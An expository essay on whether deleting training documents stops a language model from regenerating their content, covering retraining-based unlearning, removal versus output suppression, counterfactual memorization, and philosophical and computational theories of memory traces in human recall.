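# Whether Deleting Training Examples Removes Content a Language Model Can Regenerate

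## What deleting a training example means

A language model is a program that writes text, and developers train it on a very large collection of existing text. They may later have reason to delete a document from that collection, for example because a person withdraws consent to the use of their data, a publisher objects to copying, or someone notices that the document explains how to make a poison. Deleting the document and training a new model without it often solves the problem, but sometimes the new model can still produce what the document contained, because the remaining text contains enough information to reconstruct it.

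In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 34 billion tokens (word pieces) of educational web pages and collected passages that it could recite. One passage introduces the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution and then quotes it, beginning "In all criminal prosecutions, the accused shall enjoy". The researchers deleted every exact copy of the passage from the training data and trained a second model from scratch on the rest. Given the first half of the passage, the second model wrote the second half word for word.

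The likely reason, found by searching the data, is that other web pages quote the same clause with small differences. One replaces "speedy and public" with an ellipsis, and another drops the comma after "prosecutions" and writes "state" in lowercase. The filter caught only exact matches of the whole 50-token passage, so these near-copies stayed in the data. A textbook definition of dyslexia and a stock description of the "Internet of Things" also survived deletion in the same experiment.

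### How a model comes to write a sentence

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a fixed formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The main model in the experiment above had 1.6 billion of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the formula produces a probability for each possible next token.

Training starts from random weights. The software takes a batch of passages and checks, at each position, what probability $p$ the model gave to the token that actually follows. It charges a penalty of $-\log p$, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The average penalty over the batch is the loss $L$. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

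$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w L$$

Here $\nabla_w L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is a small constant that sets the step size. Liu and colleagues repeated this step 32,000 times, with about a million tokens in each batch. Each passage shifts a huge number of weights slightly, and those same weights carry the effects of all the other passages, so the procedure never stores a passage in a place of its own.

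A user supplies a prompt, which is the opening tokens of the text. The software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each token in the rest of the Sixth Amendment passage was the retrained model's most probable next token.

### The example, its influence and its content

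A deletion request can concern the training example itself, which is a document or passage in the data. It can instead concern the example's influence, which is its effect on the model's weights, or the content, which is what an output conveys, regardless of which document the model learned it from.

A corpus of three sentences is enough to pull these apart. The first two come from an illustration in Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a paper by machine-learning researchers and legal scholars:

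- Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday.
- Susan lives in Philadelphia.
- Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday.

Suppose a training set includes three sentences stating that Carlos will be at a party at Susan's house, that Susan lives in Philadelphia, and that Carlos will be in Philadelphia, along with billions of others that supply ordinary English and common sense. If we delete the third sentence and train a new model on the rest, the deleted sentence has no influence on the new weights. But a model that connects the first two can still state where Carlos will be. Deleting the sentence about Susan's home city instead would not work much better, because a party at her house and a guest in Philadelphia together suggest where she lives.

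The deduction is not certain because, as Bogen and colleagues note, Carlos might attend by video call. They also point out that even a wrong inference about a person can violate that person's privacy, so the uncertainty would do little to reassure someone who wanted Carlos's movements kept out of the model.

In the paper's terms, observed information is data that training presents to the model directly. Latent information is what someone can derive or elicit from the trained model although no training example states it. Deletion applies to observed information, because one can search and edit a dataset. If a piece of information, such as a phone number, depends on nothing else in the data, deleting the examples that state it should work well. The paper's example of Susan's number, 555-123-4567, is a poor one, because its last seven digits count upward and a model that has seen other placeholder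 numbers might well produce it without having seen any record of Susan.

Which of the three a person needs deleted depends on their complaint. Bogen and colleagues argue that if nobody asked for the person's consent, removing their data may suffice, even if the model can still infer things about them from data that others gave with proper consent. If the person objects to what the model reveals, their complaint is about content, and the same deletion may achieve nothing.

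### Why retraining became the standard

Machine unlearning is research on how to undo a model's training on chosen examples. Researchers divide the training data $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, the examples to delete, and a retain set $D_r$, everything else. The retrained reference model is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Exact unlearning is any procedure whose result is equivalent to that reference. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, made the equivalence precise. Write $A$ for the training procedure and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

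$$\Pr[\,U(A(D), D_f) \in S\,] = \Pr[\,A(D_r) \in S\,]$$

The definition compares probabilities because training is random. The starting weights and the order of the batches are both random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Comparing two models weight by weight therefore can't show whether the deletion worked. Instead, the distributions of models that the two procedures could produce must match.

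Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the forget set, but does not require the result to be equivalent to a model retrained without that set. Sometimes a proof bounds how far the result can be from retraining, under stated assumptions, but often the only evidence is a set of measurements.

*A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) credits Cao and Yang (2015) with introducing machine unlearning. Their learning algorithm used a small number of sums computed from the data, rather than the data itself, so they could delete a record by updating the sums, much as a teacher can remove one exam mark from an average without regrading the class. This does not work for neural networks, because each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. If a passage appears in the batch at step 500, it changes the weights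 used to compute step 501, and so affects every later step. Subtracting the change made at step 500 would leave thousands of later effects in place. Bourtoule and colleagues knew of no efficient way to measure how a single example had affected a network's final weights, and without that measurement one cannot tell what to subtract.

That left two safe options, which were to restore a copy of the weights saved before the model trained on the example or to retrain from scratch. Bourtoule and colleagues were writing with privacy law in mind, particularly the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which may require a company to convince a person that their data is gone. Retraining provides what the paper calls a certificate, because data that took no part in training cannot have affected the weights. Differential privacy, which limits how much any single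 record can affect a model, did not meet their requirement because the limit cannot be zero if the model is to learn anything.

They also offered a faster way to get the same guarantee. Their training method, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, saves the weights at intervals and combines the models' predictions by vote. A deletion request then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record, starting from the last save before the record was used. On a dataset of purchases, this was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was 1.36 times as fast, with a heavy loss of accuracy unless they started from a model already trained on other data. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) uses the now usual classification, in which SISA and full retraining are exact methods and the other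 methods it tests are approximate.

The certificate covers the example and its influence, not its content. In 2019 there was little reason to ask for more, because the models in question were classifiers, which can only output a label from a fixed list and so cannot write out a deleted record. The same standard is now used for text generators, even though they can write out such a record. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) still defines success as behaving like a model retrained without the forget set, though it also describes such a model as giving uninformative or irrelevant answers about the deleted material. The Sixth Amendment case shows that a retrained model does not always answer this way.

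The cost of retraining also makes it hard to use a retrained model as the standard for deletion. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) compares its method with a retrained model in a small test involving invented facts. For hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in a model with 70 billion weights, where retraining would be very expensive, it instead uses a target of 25%, the score expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test. A model retrained without the hazardous documents might score above 25% by reasoning from ordinary knowledge of computers. It would then count as a perfect deletion under the first standard but fail the second.

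### Removal and output suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that people now use the word "unlearning" for two different goals and routinely confuse them. Removal eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the model. Output suppression keeps chosen content out of the model's output, whatever its weights encode. A developer can attempt suppression by training the model further to avoid a topic, or by putting a filter between the model and the user. They revised the paper in 2025, and a version appeared that year in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025).

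A filter can suppress content without removing it, since it leaves the weights unchanged. Less obviously, removal does not guarantee suppression. The paper's main reason is that useful models generalise. Even if developers deleted every copyrighted image of Spiderman they could find, a model might still draw him from related material. The paper's example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The data included personal photographs from places like Disney World and no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it first looks, because Mickey Mouse appeared in the photographs. The case is more like the near-copies of the Sixth Amendment than an invention from unrelated parts.

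The harder objection to answer, it seems to me, is that nobody can say in advance which examples belong in the forget set. If the aim is to remove Spiderman, a narrow set would leave pictures of children in Spiderman costumes in the training data. A broad one might include comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human figure, and deleting all of those would ruin the model for much else. Retraining without the data is therefore not a fixed standard, because someone has to decide which data to remove, and the retrained model can still learn the content from any relevant examples they leave in.

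The prompt can also bring information back. In one scenario, a developer retrains a model without any data about a certain person. A user then supplies the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people. No forget set limited to that person's own records would prevent this.

The argument in the 2024 paper is largely conceptual. Liu and colleagues ran the retraining experiment for text and reached the same conclusion, that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a particular sequence. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Nicolas Papernot co-wrote both papers, as well as the 2019 paper that made retraining the baseline.

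Later work has mostly adopted this vocabulary. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) proposes reserving the term for deleting a precisely specified forget set, with a result at least approximately indistinguishable from retraining, and calling the rest output control. It acknowledges that output control is often all a deployment needs. The accompanying conference slides add a schematic case with the opposite result from the Sixth Amendment example. A model learns to solve a type of problem from some examples. If its outputs on those examples are suppressed, it can still solve new problems, but if it is retrained without them, it loses the ability. What retraining removes depends on whether the remaining data teaches the same thing. In the slides' case nothing else does, whereas many other pages teach the Sixth Amendment.

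The disagreement over goals determines what counts as a good answer. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some researchers want the model to avoid the deleted content, some want it to reply "I don't know", and others want the answer a retrained model would give, which may be a specific wrong answer. If the content is regenerable, meaning that a model can still produce it after every example chosen for deletion is gone, the retrained model's answer may also be correct. A method that matched that answer would then look like a failure to researchers who wanted the model to avoid the content or say "I don't know".

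### Completion, extraction and three kinds of content

To test whether a model can produce a known text, Liu and colleagues prompt it with the first part and check whether it generates the rest. In their main experiments, the prompt is the first 25 tokens, and the model passes if greedy decoding produces the next 25 exactly. This is verbatim completion, whereas extraction also requires showing that the text was in the training data.

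Completing a passage does not by itself prove that the passage was in the model's training data, though it is easy to mistake it for proof. Picking 25 tokens at random from a vocabulary of some 50,000 would produce the right sequence about once in $10^{117}$ tries. But a model does not pick at random, and a list that counts upward or a much-quoted law has few plausible continuations. The retrained model completed the Sixth Amendment passage even though, by the exact-match rule used for the deletion, the passage was no longer in its data, so this was completion without extraction. Under a looser rule that counts a passage as present if it shares any run of five tokens with a training document, the near-copies would put the passage back in the data, and the same completion would count as extraction.

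Verbatim completion is a suitable test for only one kind of regenerable content, a particular text, because a tester can compare the output with the original token by token. Facts are harder to test for because a model can express them in many ways. It may answer incorrectly when asked where Carlos is but correctly when asked who Susan's guests are. A third kind of content is methods, or ways of doing something, which a tester can detect when a model handles a new problem. Bogen and colleagues give the example of high-school chemistry, which is harmless and widely taught but can be used to derive formulas for toxic molecules, even if no textbook in the data mentions them.

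## Stored traces and reconstruction in human memory

A person can describe a past event correctly without keeping any record of it. Someone who ate breakfast at home on a particular Tuesday last year can probably say what they ate and where they sat, because they know their routine. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much of ordinary remembering works this way and whether it counts as remembering.

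### Bartlett's readers

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued in *Remembering* (1932) that people reconstruct what they remember. He had people read a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and write it down from memory, first after about 15 minutes and again days, months or sometimes years later. In the tale, two young men from Egulac go to the river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid, and one of them goes. During the fighting he hears the warriors say that he is wounded, but he feels nothing wrong and decides that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells people what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

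The written versions grew shorter and more conventional. Readers dropped names and odd details, and some left out the ghosts altogether. They changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing. They also added reasons that the tale does not give, linking its events in a way that made sense to an English reader. Bartlett concluded that readers were rebuilding the tale rather than retrieving a copy. In his account, they worked from a few retained details and a schema, which is organised knowledge of what things of a certain kind are usually like.

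Bartlett tested people at irregular intervals and gave few figures. Bergman and Roediger later repeated the study more carefully. Their data show that the share of recalled statements with major distortions rose with the delay. Spens and Burgess (2026) reproduce these data in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*.

Errors like these show that people reconstruct memories, but not where the correct parts come from. In *Simulationism and Memory Traces*, De Brigard describes an experiment by Brewer and Treyens (1981) in which participants waited in an academic office, not knowing that the researchers had chosen every object in it. Some objects, such as a telephone, were typical of offices, and others, such as a cowboy hat, were not. In a surprise test in another room, participants were more likely to "recognise" an object that had not been there if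 it was typical of offices. So a participant who correctly reports the telephone may have kept a trace of it, meaning information retained because of that particular experience, or may simply know that offices have telephones. A correct report of the cowboy hat is much better evidence of a trace.

### The causal theory, condition by condition

Philosophers mostly discuss this problem for episodic memory, which is memory for events in one's own life. Semantic memory, or memory for facts, can concern the same events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) gives the example of someone who has no episodic memory of visiting the CN Tower as a child, but knows that they did because their parents told them later.

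C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, in a 1966 paper also called *Remembering*, tried to state what the difference consists in. Their causal theory begins with three conditions. A person remembers an event only if

1. the person now represents the event, within certain limits of accuracy,
2. the person experienced the event, and
3. that experience played a causal part in producing the present representation.

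Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, show why the third condition is needed with the example of Roger, a man who attends a magic show. An accident then erases his memory of his past and leaves him prone to inventing stories about it, and one of these stories happens to match the show in every detail. Roger was at the show and represents it accurately, but he isn't remembering it, because the match is a coincidence.

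The third condition is still too weak because it counts relearning as remembering. In Martin and Deutscher's example, which Langland-Hassan retells in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, Kent has an accident and describes it to his friend Gray. A second accident destroys Kent's memory of the first. Gray then tells him all about the first accident, and Kent eventually forgets that Gray did so and believes he remembers it himself. Kent's experience did cause his present representation, since without it he would have had nothing to tell Gray, but the information reached him through Gray. Martin and Deutscher therefore add that the experience must have produced a state in the person, called a trace, that still contributes when the person recalls the event. Prompted recall can still count as remembering, even if a friend supplies most of the details, provided that a trace also contributes.

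Even this allows a strange case in which an experience leaves a man so suggestible that he believes whatever anyone tells him about his past, and someone then describes that very experience to him. His suggestibility came from the experience and helps produce his belief, but it carries no information about what happened. To exclude this case, Martin and Deutscher require the trace to be a "structural analogue" of the experience, roughly as the groove in a record is an analogue of the music. Michaelian and Robins think this commits the theory to a particular and now unpopular account of how the mind represents things. They instead require only that the trace represent the event.

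Under this theory, a painter who believes he is inventing a scene may in fact be remembering one from his childhood, if a trace of it is guiding what he paints. Whether he is remembering depends on where the content came from, and he may be wrong about that. Many people find this consequence odd, while others think it is right.

The main objection comes from memory science. The theory works only if each trace belongs to one event, since otherwise linking a recollection to its trace would not settle which event the person is remembering. But many researchers think that memories overlap in the same network of connections between neurons. According to Michaelian and Robins, several experiences may shape one trace, and several traces may contribute to one recollection. Some defenders of the theory reply that the evidence is less clear, because the brain can reopen and update a trace that is still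 used to recall only one event. Langland-Hassan concedes that nobody yet knows how often updating mixes events together.

### Remembering without a trace

Kourken Michaelian defended a version of the causal theory but later rejected the causal condition entirely. In the 2022 version of his simulation theory that De Brigard sets out, remembering an event requires only that the person now represents it and that the representation comes from a properly functioning, and therefore reliable, system for constructing episodes, which is aimed at an event from the person's own past. The person needs no trace of the event and need not even have represented it at the time.

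Two kinds of evidence led him and others to this view. First, memory errors tend to be plausible, as with the office, which is what one would expect if remembering means working out what probably happened. Second, remembering has a lot in common with imagining. People with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for forming new memories of events, often struggle to imagine future events too. Someone imagining next week's dinner uses material from many past dinners but none from that dinner, which hasn't happened yet. If recalling last week's dinner is the same process, it might not need material from that dinner either.

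An obvious objection is that Kent would count as remembering his accident after his talk with Gray, since listening to a trustworthy friend is a reliable way to learn what happened. Michaelian at first tried to distinguish Kent's case from remembering, but later decided there was no good reason to. He also accepts that people can remember an event they were present at but did not experience.

Langland-Hassan takes the objection further. Suppose his exercise log shows he went running 459 days ago. He has worn the same running shoes for two years and tied them many times, so he can picture tying them that day, and the picture is probably accurate. The simulation theory seems to imply that he remembers tying them that day. A simulation theorist can also accept this, but then "remembering" covers almost any routine event that a person has reason to believe happened.

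His harder question is why going to a familiar grocery store matters for remembering the trip, when you already knew the store well enough to picture a visit before you left home. An hour after the trip, you can say what you did there, and you could not have done so without going. It is difficult to explain why without saying that the trip left some trace in memory.

De Brigard, who published his own simulation theory in 2014, now agrees that the theory needs traces. He imagines that he and a friend watch a boat capsize, and that the next day he can recall it but she cannot. They had the same experience and presumably have similar knowledge of boats, so the difference must lie in what each retained. He also cites experiments with propranolol, a drug that can erase an animal's conditioned response if given just after the memory has become active again. The drug affects the memory of one situation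 but not memories formed before or after it, so it must be altering something specific to that experience. Both arguments show that experiences leave specific traces, but neither shows that every accurate recollection uses one, as the causal theory would require.

### Traces with less in them

De Brigard proposes that a memory trace is a disposition, like a glass's disposition to break. When the boat capsizes, the sight and the sound activate different parts of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and cells in the hippocampus form an index linking them. Later, a question about boats reactivates part of the pattern, the activity spreads to the index, and the index helps restore the rest. The trace is the network's tendency to return to roughly the state it was in when the boat capsized. The process is noisy and can activate neighbouring associations, so the same mechanism produces both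 accurate memories and plausible errors.

The network changes over time, so the recalled content can differ from the original. Before De Brigard spoke English, he learned the chorus of a Beatles song by sound. Years later he heard it again, sang along and understood the words for the first time.

Markus Werning's *Predicting the Past from Minimal Traces* (2020) defends trace minimalism, the view that a memory trace is a causal link between experience and recall and carries no representational content. On this view, general knowledge supplies the content, and the brain predicts the past from a very sparse trace, much as it interprets the present from sparse signals at the eyes and ears. Werning objects to the simulation theory because a system with no causal link to past events could be reliable about them only by luck.

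The suggestible man poses a difficulty for Werning's account, because his state was also a causal link without content. Michaelian and Robins, discussing earlier theories in which experience passes no content to recall, observed that nobody had yet convincingly explained which causal links are the right sort. Werning can answer that the link has to work through the ordinary process of recall, and that a general readiness to believe other people does not. That seems a fair reply, though it leaves much for neuroscience to explain.

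Langland-Hassan keeps the causal condition but identifies a different cause. He compares traces to stage props, which a theatre company reuses in many productions. He made saag paneer once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He has made steel-cut oatmeal about once a week for three months and cannot remember the first time, although he can picture it just as clearly. More experience has improved his props for oatmeal, so worse props can't explain the forgetting. He suggests that he instead lost the belief that he had done this sort of thing exactly once.

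On this account, a person may remember an event if the experience produced such a "one-off" belief, the person has kept that belief ever since, and it now helps produce the representation, together with suitable props. The props for the saag paneer (the kitchen, the pans, the look of spinach with spices) may all be older than the event. Kent does not meet these conditions because his belief about the accident began with Gray's account of it. The suggestible man does not meet them either, because his state is neither a one-off belief nor a prop.

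One could object that the one-off belief is itself a trace. Langland-Hassan answers that his proposal still allows every prop to serve many events, which was the point at issue. Both can be right. A person retains the belief because of one experience, so it is a trace in the sense used here, though a very small one. It also works only for events that the person thinks are unique, and Langland-Hassan describes a second kind of causal link for other events. He adds that whether his proposal is correct depends on how people actually recall events, which is a question for experiments.

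### Models that store some things and rebuild the rest

*A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) simulates this division of labour with two artificial neural networks. One represents the hippocampus. It stores each of 10,000 simple pictures after a single exposure and returns the whole picture when given part of it.

The researchers then feed this network random noise, which makes it produce one stored picture after another. This represents replay, in which the hippocampus reactivates past patterns of activity during rest. The replayed pictures train the other network, which mainly represents the neocortex. One half of it compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the picture from the list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. Because the list is too short to hold every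 point of the picture, the network learns to rely on what the pictures have in common. After training, it can complete a partial picture without the hippocampal network.

This reliance on common features distorts what the network recalls. When Spens and Burgess trained it on handwritten digits, the digits it rebuilt varied less than the originals, and oddly written ones came out looking more ordinary. When given scenes viewed from unusually close up or far away, the network rebuilt them as if seen from a more typical distance, and people make the same error.

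In a fuller version of the model, the hippocampal network stores the short list of numbers and any parts of the picture that the neocortical network predicted badly, rather than the whole picture. At recall, the neocortical network generates a scene from the list, and the stored details replace the corresponding parts of that scene. Spens and Burgess tested this by adding white squares to familiar scenes. When they raised the threshold for counting a detail as badly predicted, the model stored fewer details, and the scenes it recalled became more typical and less accurate.

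*Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* (2024) presents Sen Cheng's scenario construction framework, which similarly separates the stored trace from what is reconstructed at recall. The trace holds only the gist of an episode. At recall, it reactivates general concepts that were active during the episode, and further knowledge fills these out into a scenario, which the person experiences as the memory. A detailed recollection therefore doesn't prove that the trace is detailed. The framework also offers an answer to simulation theorists, since it allows remembering and imagining to produce very similar scenarios even if only remembering begins with a trace of the episode.

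Spens and Burgess's 2026 model applies the idea to stories, using the language model Mistral 7B to represent the neocortex. To store a story, the software compresses it into a gist vector, a list of numbers that takes up one token's space in the language model's input. It then splits the story into phrases, measures how poorly the language model predicts each phrase from the gist, and keeps the worst-predicted ones. To recall the story, the language model receives the opening line, the gist and the stored phrases, and writes out what happened.

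One story was about a girl's trip to an aquarium. The model stored the gist and the detail that she napped on the way. The recalled version was roughly right, but it included a shark tank as her favourite part, which was not in the original. Sharks are a reasonable guess about an aquarium, and nothing in the stored trace ruled them out.

Spens and Burgess compared five ways of handling 500 such stories:

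- store nothing, and have the language model imagine how the story continues
- store only the gist
- store the gist and one surprising detail
- store the gist and three surprising details
- store the whole story

For each, they measured the trace's length in tokens and how close the recalled story was in meaning to the original. They found a trade-off between trace size and recall accuracy, with gist plus details striking a balance between the extremes. Their score compares the overall meaning of two texts, so it probably understates what is lost when a recalled story keeps its subject but gets the particulars wrong, as with the shark tank.

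De Brigard objects to the idea that the hippocampus stores a compressed memory. He asks what would decompress it, and why the brain would keep a second version of what the neocortex already represents. In Spens and Burgess's model, the neocortex does the decompressing, and the compressed gist is useful because it specifies which of the many things the neocortex could generate actually happened. De Brigard also points out that researchers have failed to read the content of a memory from hippocampal activity alone. This argument is harder to answer, and Spens and Burgess describe their work as primarily a model of psychological data, not neural data.

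The 2026 model also shows how a trace can move from the hippocampus to the neocortex. To imitate this slow transfer, Spens and Burgess trained the language model on its own recalled versions of the 500 stories, then questioned it without giving it any stored gist or details. Before this training, the language model guessed from general knowledge that a woman named Jane had been late for her first day at work because of traffic. Afterwards it answered correctly that she had overslept. That answer depended on Jane's story, so the neocortical network now held a trace of it, mixed in with everything else it had learned.

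Training the network on new stories altered that trace, and its version of Jane's story gradually changed until she was saving up to buy a house. The network also forgot faster than people do, which Spens and Burgess take as a sign that the brain has ways of protecting old memories that their model lacks.

They also trained five copies of the language model, each on Wikipedia articles about a different subject, and then trained all five on "The War of the Ghosts", the story Bartlett used. The copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged the man's wound. In the version from the copy trained on sport, the men played football and the Egulac men won. All five copies had been trained on the same story, so the differences in what they added came from their earlier training.

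### What a lost trace costs

A small calculation shows why surprising details are the ones worth storing. Suppose someone is trying to recall how long a film lasted. From general knowledge, they expect films to run for about 100 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, which means that about two thirds of films fall between 90 and 110. Their trace of this film indicates 120 minutes, also with a standard deviation of 10. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average that gives more weight to whichever source is more precise:

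$$\hat{x} = \frac{\mu/\sigma_g^2 + t/\sigma_t^2}{1/\sigma_g^2 + 1/\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the value from general knowledge, $t$ is the value from the trace, and $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_t$ are their standard deviations. With these numbers,

$$\hat{x} = \frac{100/100 + 120/100}{1/100 + 1/100} = 110.$$

The person recalls 110 minutes, a compromise between the stored trace and the length of a typical film. If the film really lasted 120 minutes, the recalled length is off by 10 minutes toward the typical length. With a more precise trace, one with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the person would have recalled 116 minutes.

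Without the trace, the person has only general knowledge and answers 100 minutes for any film. Losing a trace adds the most error when the item is untypical. For the film that lasted 120 minutes, the error grows from 10 minutes to 20. For one that lasted 101, an accurate trace would have led the person to recall 100.5, so losing it increases the error from half a minute to one minute, which nobody would notice.

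This is hard to see in averages. Over all films, the typical (root-mean-square) error rises only from about 7 minutes to 10. Testing this person's memory on a random selection of films would show a modest decline, and a tester who used only ordinary films might conclude that the traces were still there.

In the calculation, every item has a trace of the same quality, whereas the 2026 model stores only the most surprising details. Spens and Burgess suggest that moderately surprising details may therefore be the easiest to forget, because general knowledge does not supply them and they did not stand out enough to be stored.

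### When the trace is gone and general knowledge remains

If an injury destroyed a person's memory trace of Brewer and Treyens's office but left their knowledge of offices intact, then on any of these accounts they could still say there was a telephone, but would have no particular reason to mention a cowboy hat. The philosophers disagree about what to call the correct answer about the telephone.

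For Martin and Deutscher, picturing the office after the injury is not remembering, because nothing left by the experience helped to produce the image. Werning would agree because the causal link to the experience is gone, even though the traces in his theory carry no content. On Michaelian's theory it could still be remembering, provided that the system for constructing episodes is working reliably. But that system is reliable about objects common in offices, such as telephones, and very unreliable about unusual ones, such as cowboy hats. De Brigard objects that the theory gives no principled way to decide which description of the process to use. He suggests specifying the computation and the range of conditions under which it works. On De Brigard's own account, the injury removes the network's tendency to return to the state it was in during the experience, although the person could still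 imagine an office.

Langland-Hassan's answer depends on what the injury destroyed. If the person lost a few props but still believed they had waited in such an office exactly once, they might still remember the visit by using other props. Losing that belief would prevent them from remembering the visit this way, even if they kept every prop and could picture the room perfectly.

In the Spens and Burgess models, what a person can recall after losing a hippocampal trace depends mostly on when the trace disappears. If it disappears soon after the event, the details that make the event unusual are lost too, but after long replay the neocortical network has learned much of the event and can supply it. Even then, in the 2024 model, damage to the whole hippocampal region prevents the person from re-experiencing the scene, though the main facts remain available. This fits patients with hippocampal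 damage, who often describe distant events better than recent ones. People with semantic dementia, which erodes general knowledge, tend to remember recent events better than distant ones.

Some patients with damage confined to the hippocampus can choose the more familiar of several pictures. But when they see one picture at a time and must say whether they have seen it before, they do badly if the new pictures closely resemble the old ones. Spens and Burgess suggest that the neocortex can signal that a picture is familiar because it predicts the picture well. To be sure they saw that picture and not a similar one, a person needs to remember a detail that only the original had.

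## How stored detail and general knowledge combine in a language model

Spens and Burgess built their simulated memory from two parts, a store for particular details and a network of general knowledge. An ordinary language model has only the network, so what it retains from one document is in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar, arithmetic and other documents.

### What could count as a trace

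Neuroscientists call the theory of this two-part arrangement complementary learning systems, and *Episodic looking* (2026) attributes it to McClelland and colleagues (1995). A language model learns roughly as the neocortex does in this theory, by making small adjustments over a great many examples.

Like people, language models fill gaps in what they have retained with whatever is usual, as Bartlett's readers did when they turned canoes into boats. But people often remember an event after experiencing it once, while a model usually has to be trained on a text many times before it can reproduce it. People can also know that they are remembering a particular occasion. Training does not record which document a passage came from unless the document itself gives its source, so a model can complete a passage without any information about its source. After enough repetitions, a model can also reproduce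 long passages exactly, which people rarely manage without deliberate effort.

Language models have no separate store of past examples, which limits how well they generalise. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that models fail to keep information that is irrelevant to the current task but would help with a later one. One symptom is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot state it in the other. When they gave a system a retrieval mechanism that always fetched the right past examples, it generalised better on many of their tests. Such a system would hold literal traces that a developer could delete one by one.

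A language model has a single set of weights, with no separate record of each training example that could be deleted. But one can still ask how the model would have behaved if a particular document had been missing from its training data. Retraining the model without that document is expensive but possible, and the difference between the two models is a reasonable definition of the document's trace.

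### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a number, adapting a formula that Vitaly Feldman had proposed for classifiers. The counterfactual memorization of a training example $x$ is

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

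Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on $S$, and $M$ is a score for how well that model does on $x$. The first term is the average score for models trained with the example, and the second is the average for models trained without it. For $M$, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in $x$ that the model predicts correctly when given all the tokens before them.

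To estimate this, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could subtract one group's average score from the other's. Training just one model with $x$ and one without it works badly, because the randomness of training swamps the effect of a single document. It would also require a new pair of models for every document, while the same 400 models could be used for all of them. Rankings of the documents by two separate groups of 96 models already agreed closely, which suggests that 400 was enough.

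They repeated this for news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Odd-looking text, such as tables, passages in several languages and a press release entirely in capitals, had the highest scores. The press release scored 0.65. Reports of particular events came next, including a story about a Texas student's suspension, which scored 0.28. A stock-options page generated from a template scored only 0.04. The models were small, with about 112 million weights, and they went through their data 60 times, far more often than large models usually do, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems.

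Some documents had low memorization scores because they were easy to predict whether or not a model had trained on them, and others because they were so garbled that training on them did not help much. For anyone planning a deletion, the second term of the formula is more informative than the difference, because it estimates how well a model would predict the example without training on it. A lingering sequence, a deleted text that a retrained model still completes word for word, has a high second term and a memorization score near zero.

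Zhang and colleagues drew their idea from the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, and wanted models to have only semantic memory. Their score does not quite follow that distinction, because duplicates can lower it. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-copies in the data, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.39). If an article has ten near-copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, about 94% of the models that lack the article will have trained on at least one of its copies. A model may have stored such an article firmly, but each copy scores low because no single copy is responsible.

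A low score means that deleting this one example would change little, but it does not show that the model rebuilds the text from general knowledge. The score can also overstate what a deletion would remove. The random subsets leave out most copies of the text, but a developer who deletes one copy from the full dataset leaves all the others in place.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to measure how much one document affects predictions on another, which they call counterfactual influence. For most pairs it was close to zero. The largest values came from nearly identical texts, and two differently worded reports of the same turkey recall had a small influence of 0.036. Zhang and colleagues suspect that in more capable models, a document could strongly influence another that shares its meaning but not its wording.

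### How much a trace has to supply

The amount of stored detail a model needs to reproduce a text can vary greatly. Suppose a model that never trained on a certain passage gives each of the passage's last 25 tokens a probability of 0.99. The probability that it produces all 25 is $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$. Now suppose another document ends with ten random digits. A model that never trained on that document has a one in $10^{10}$ chance of producing them correctly.

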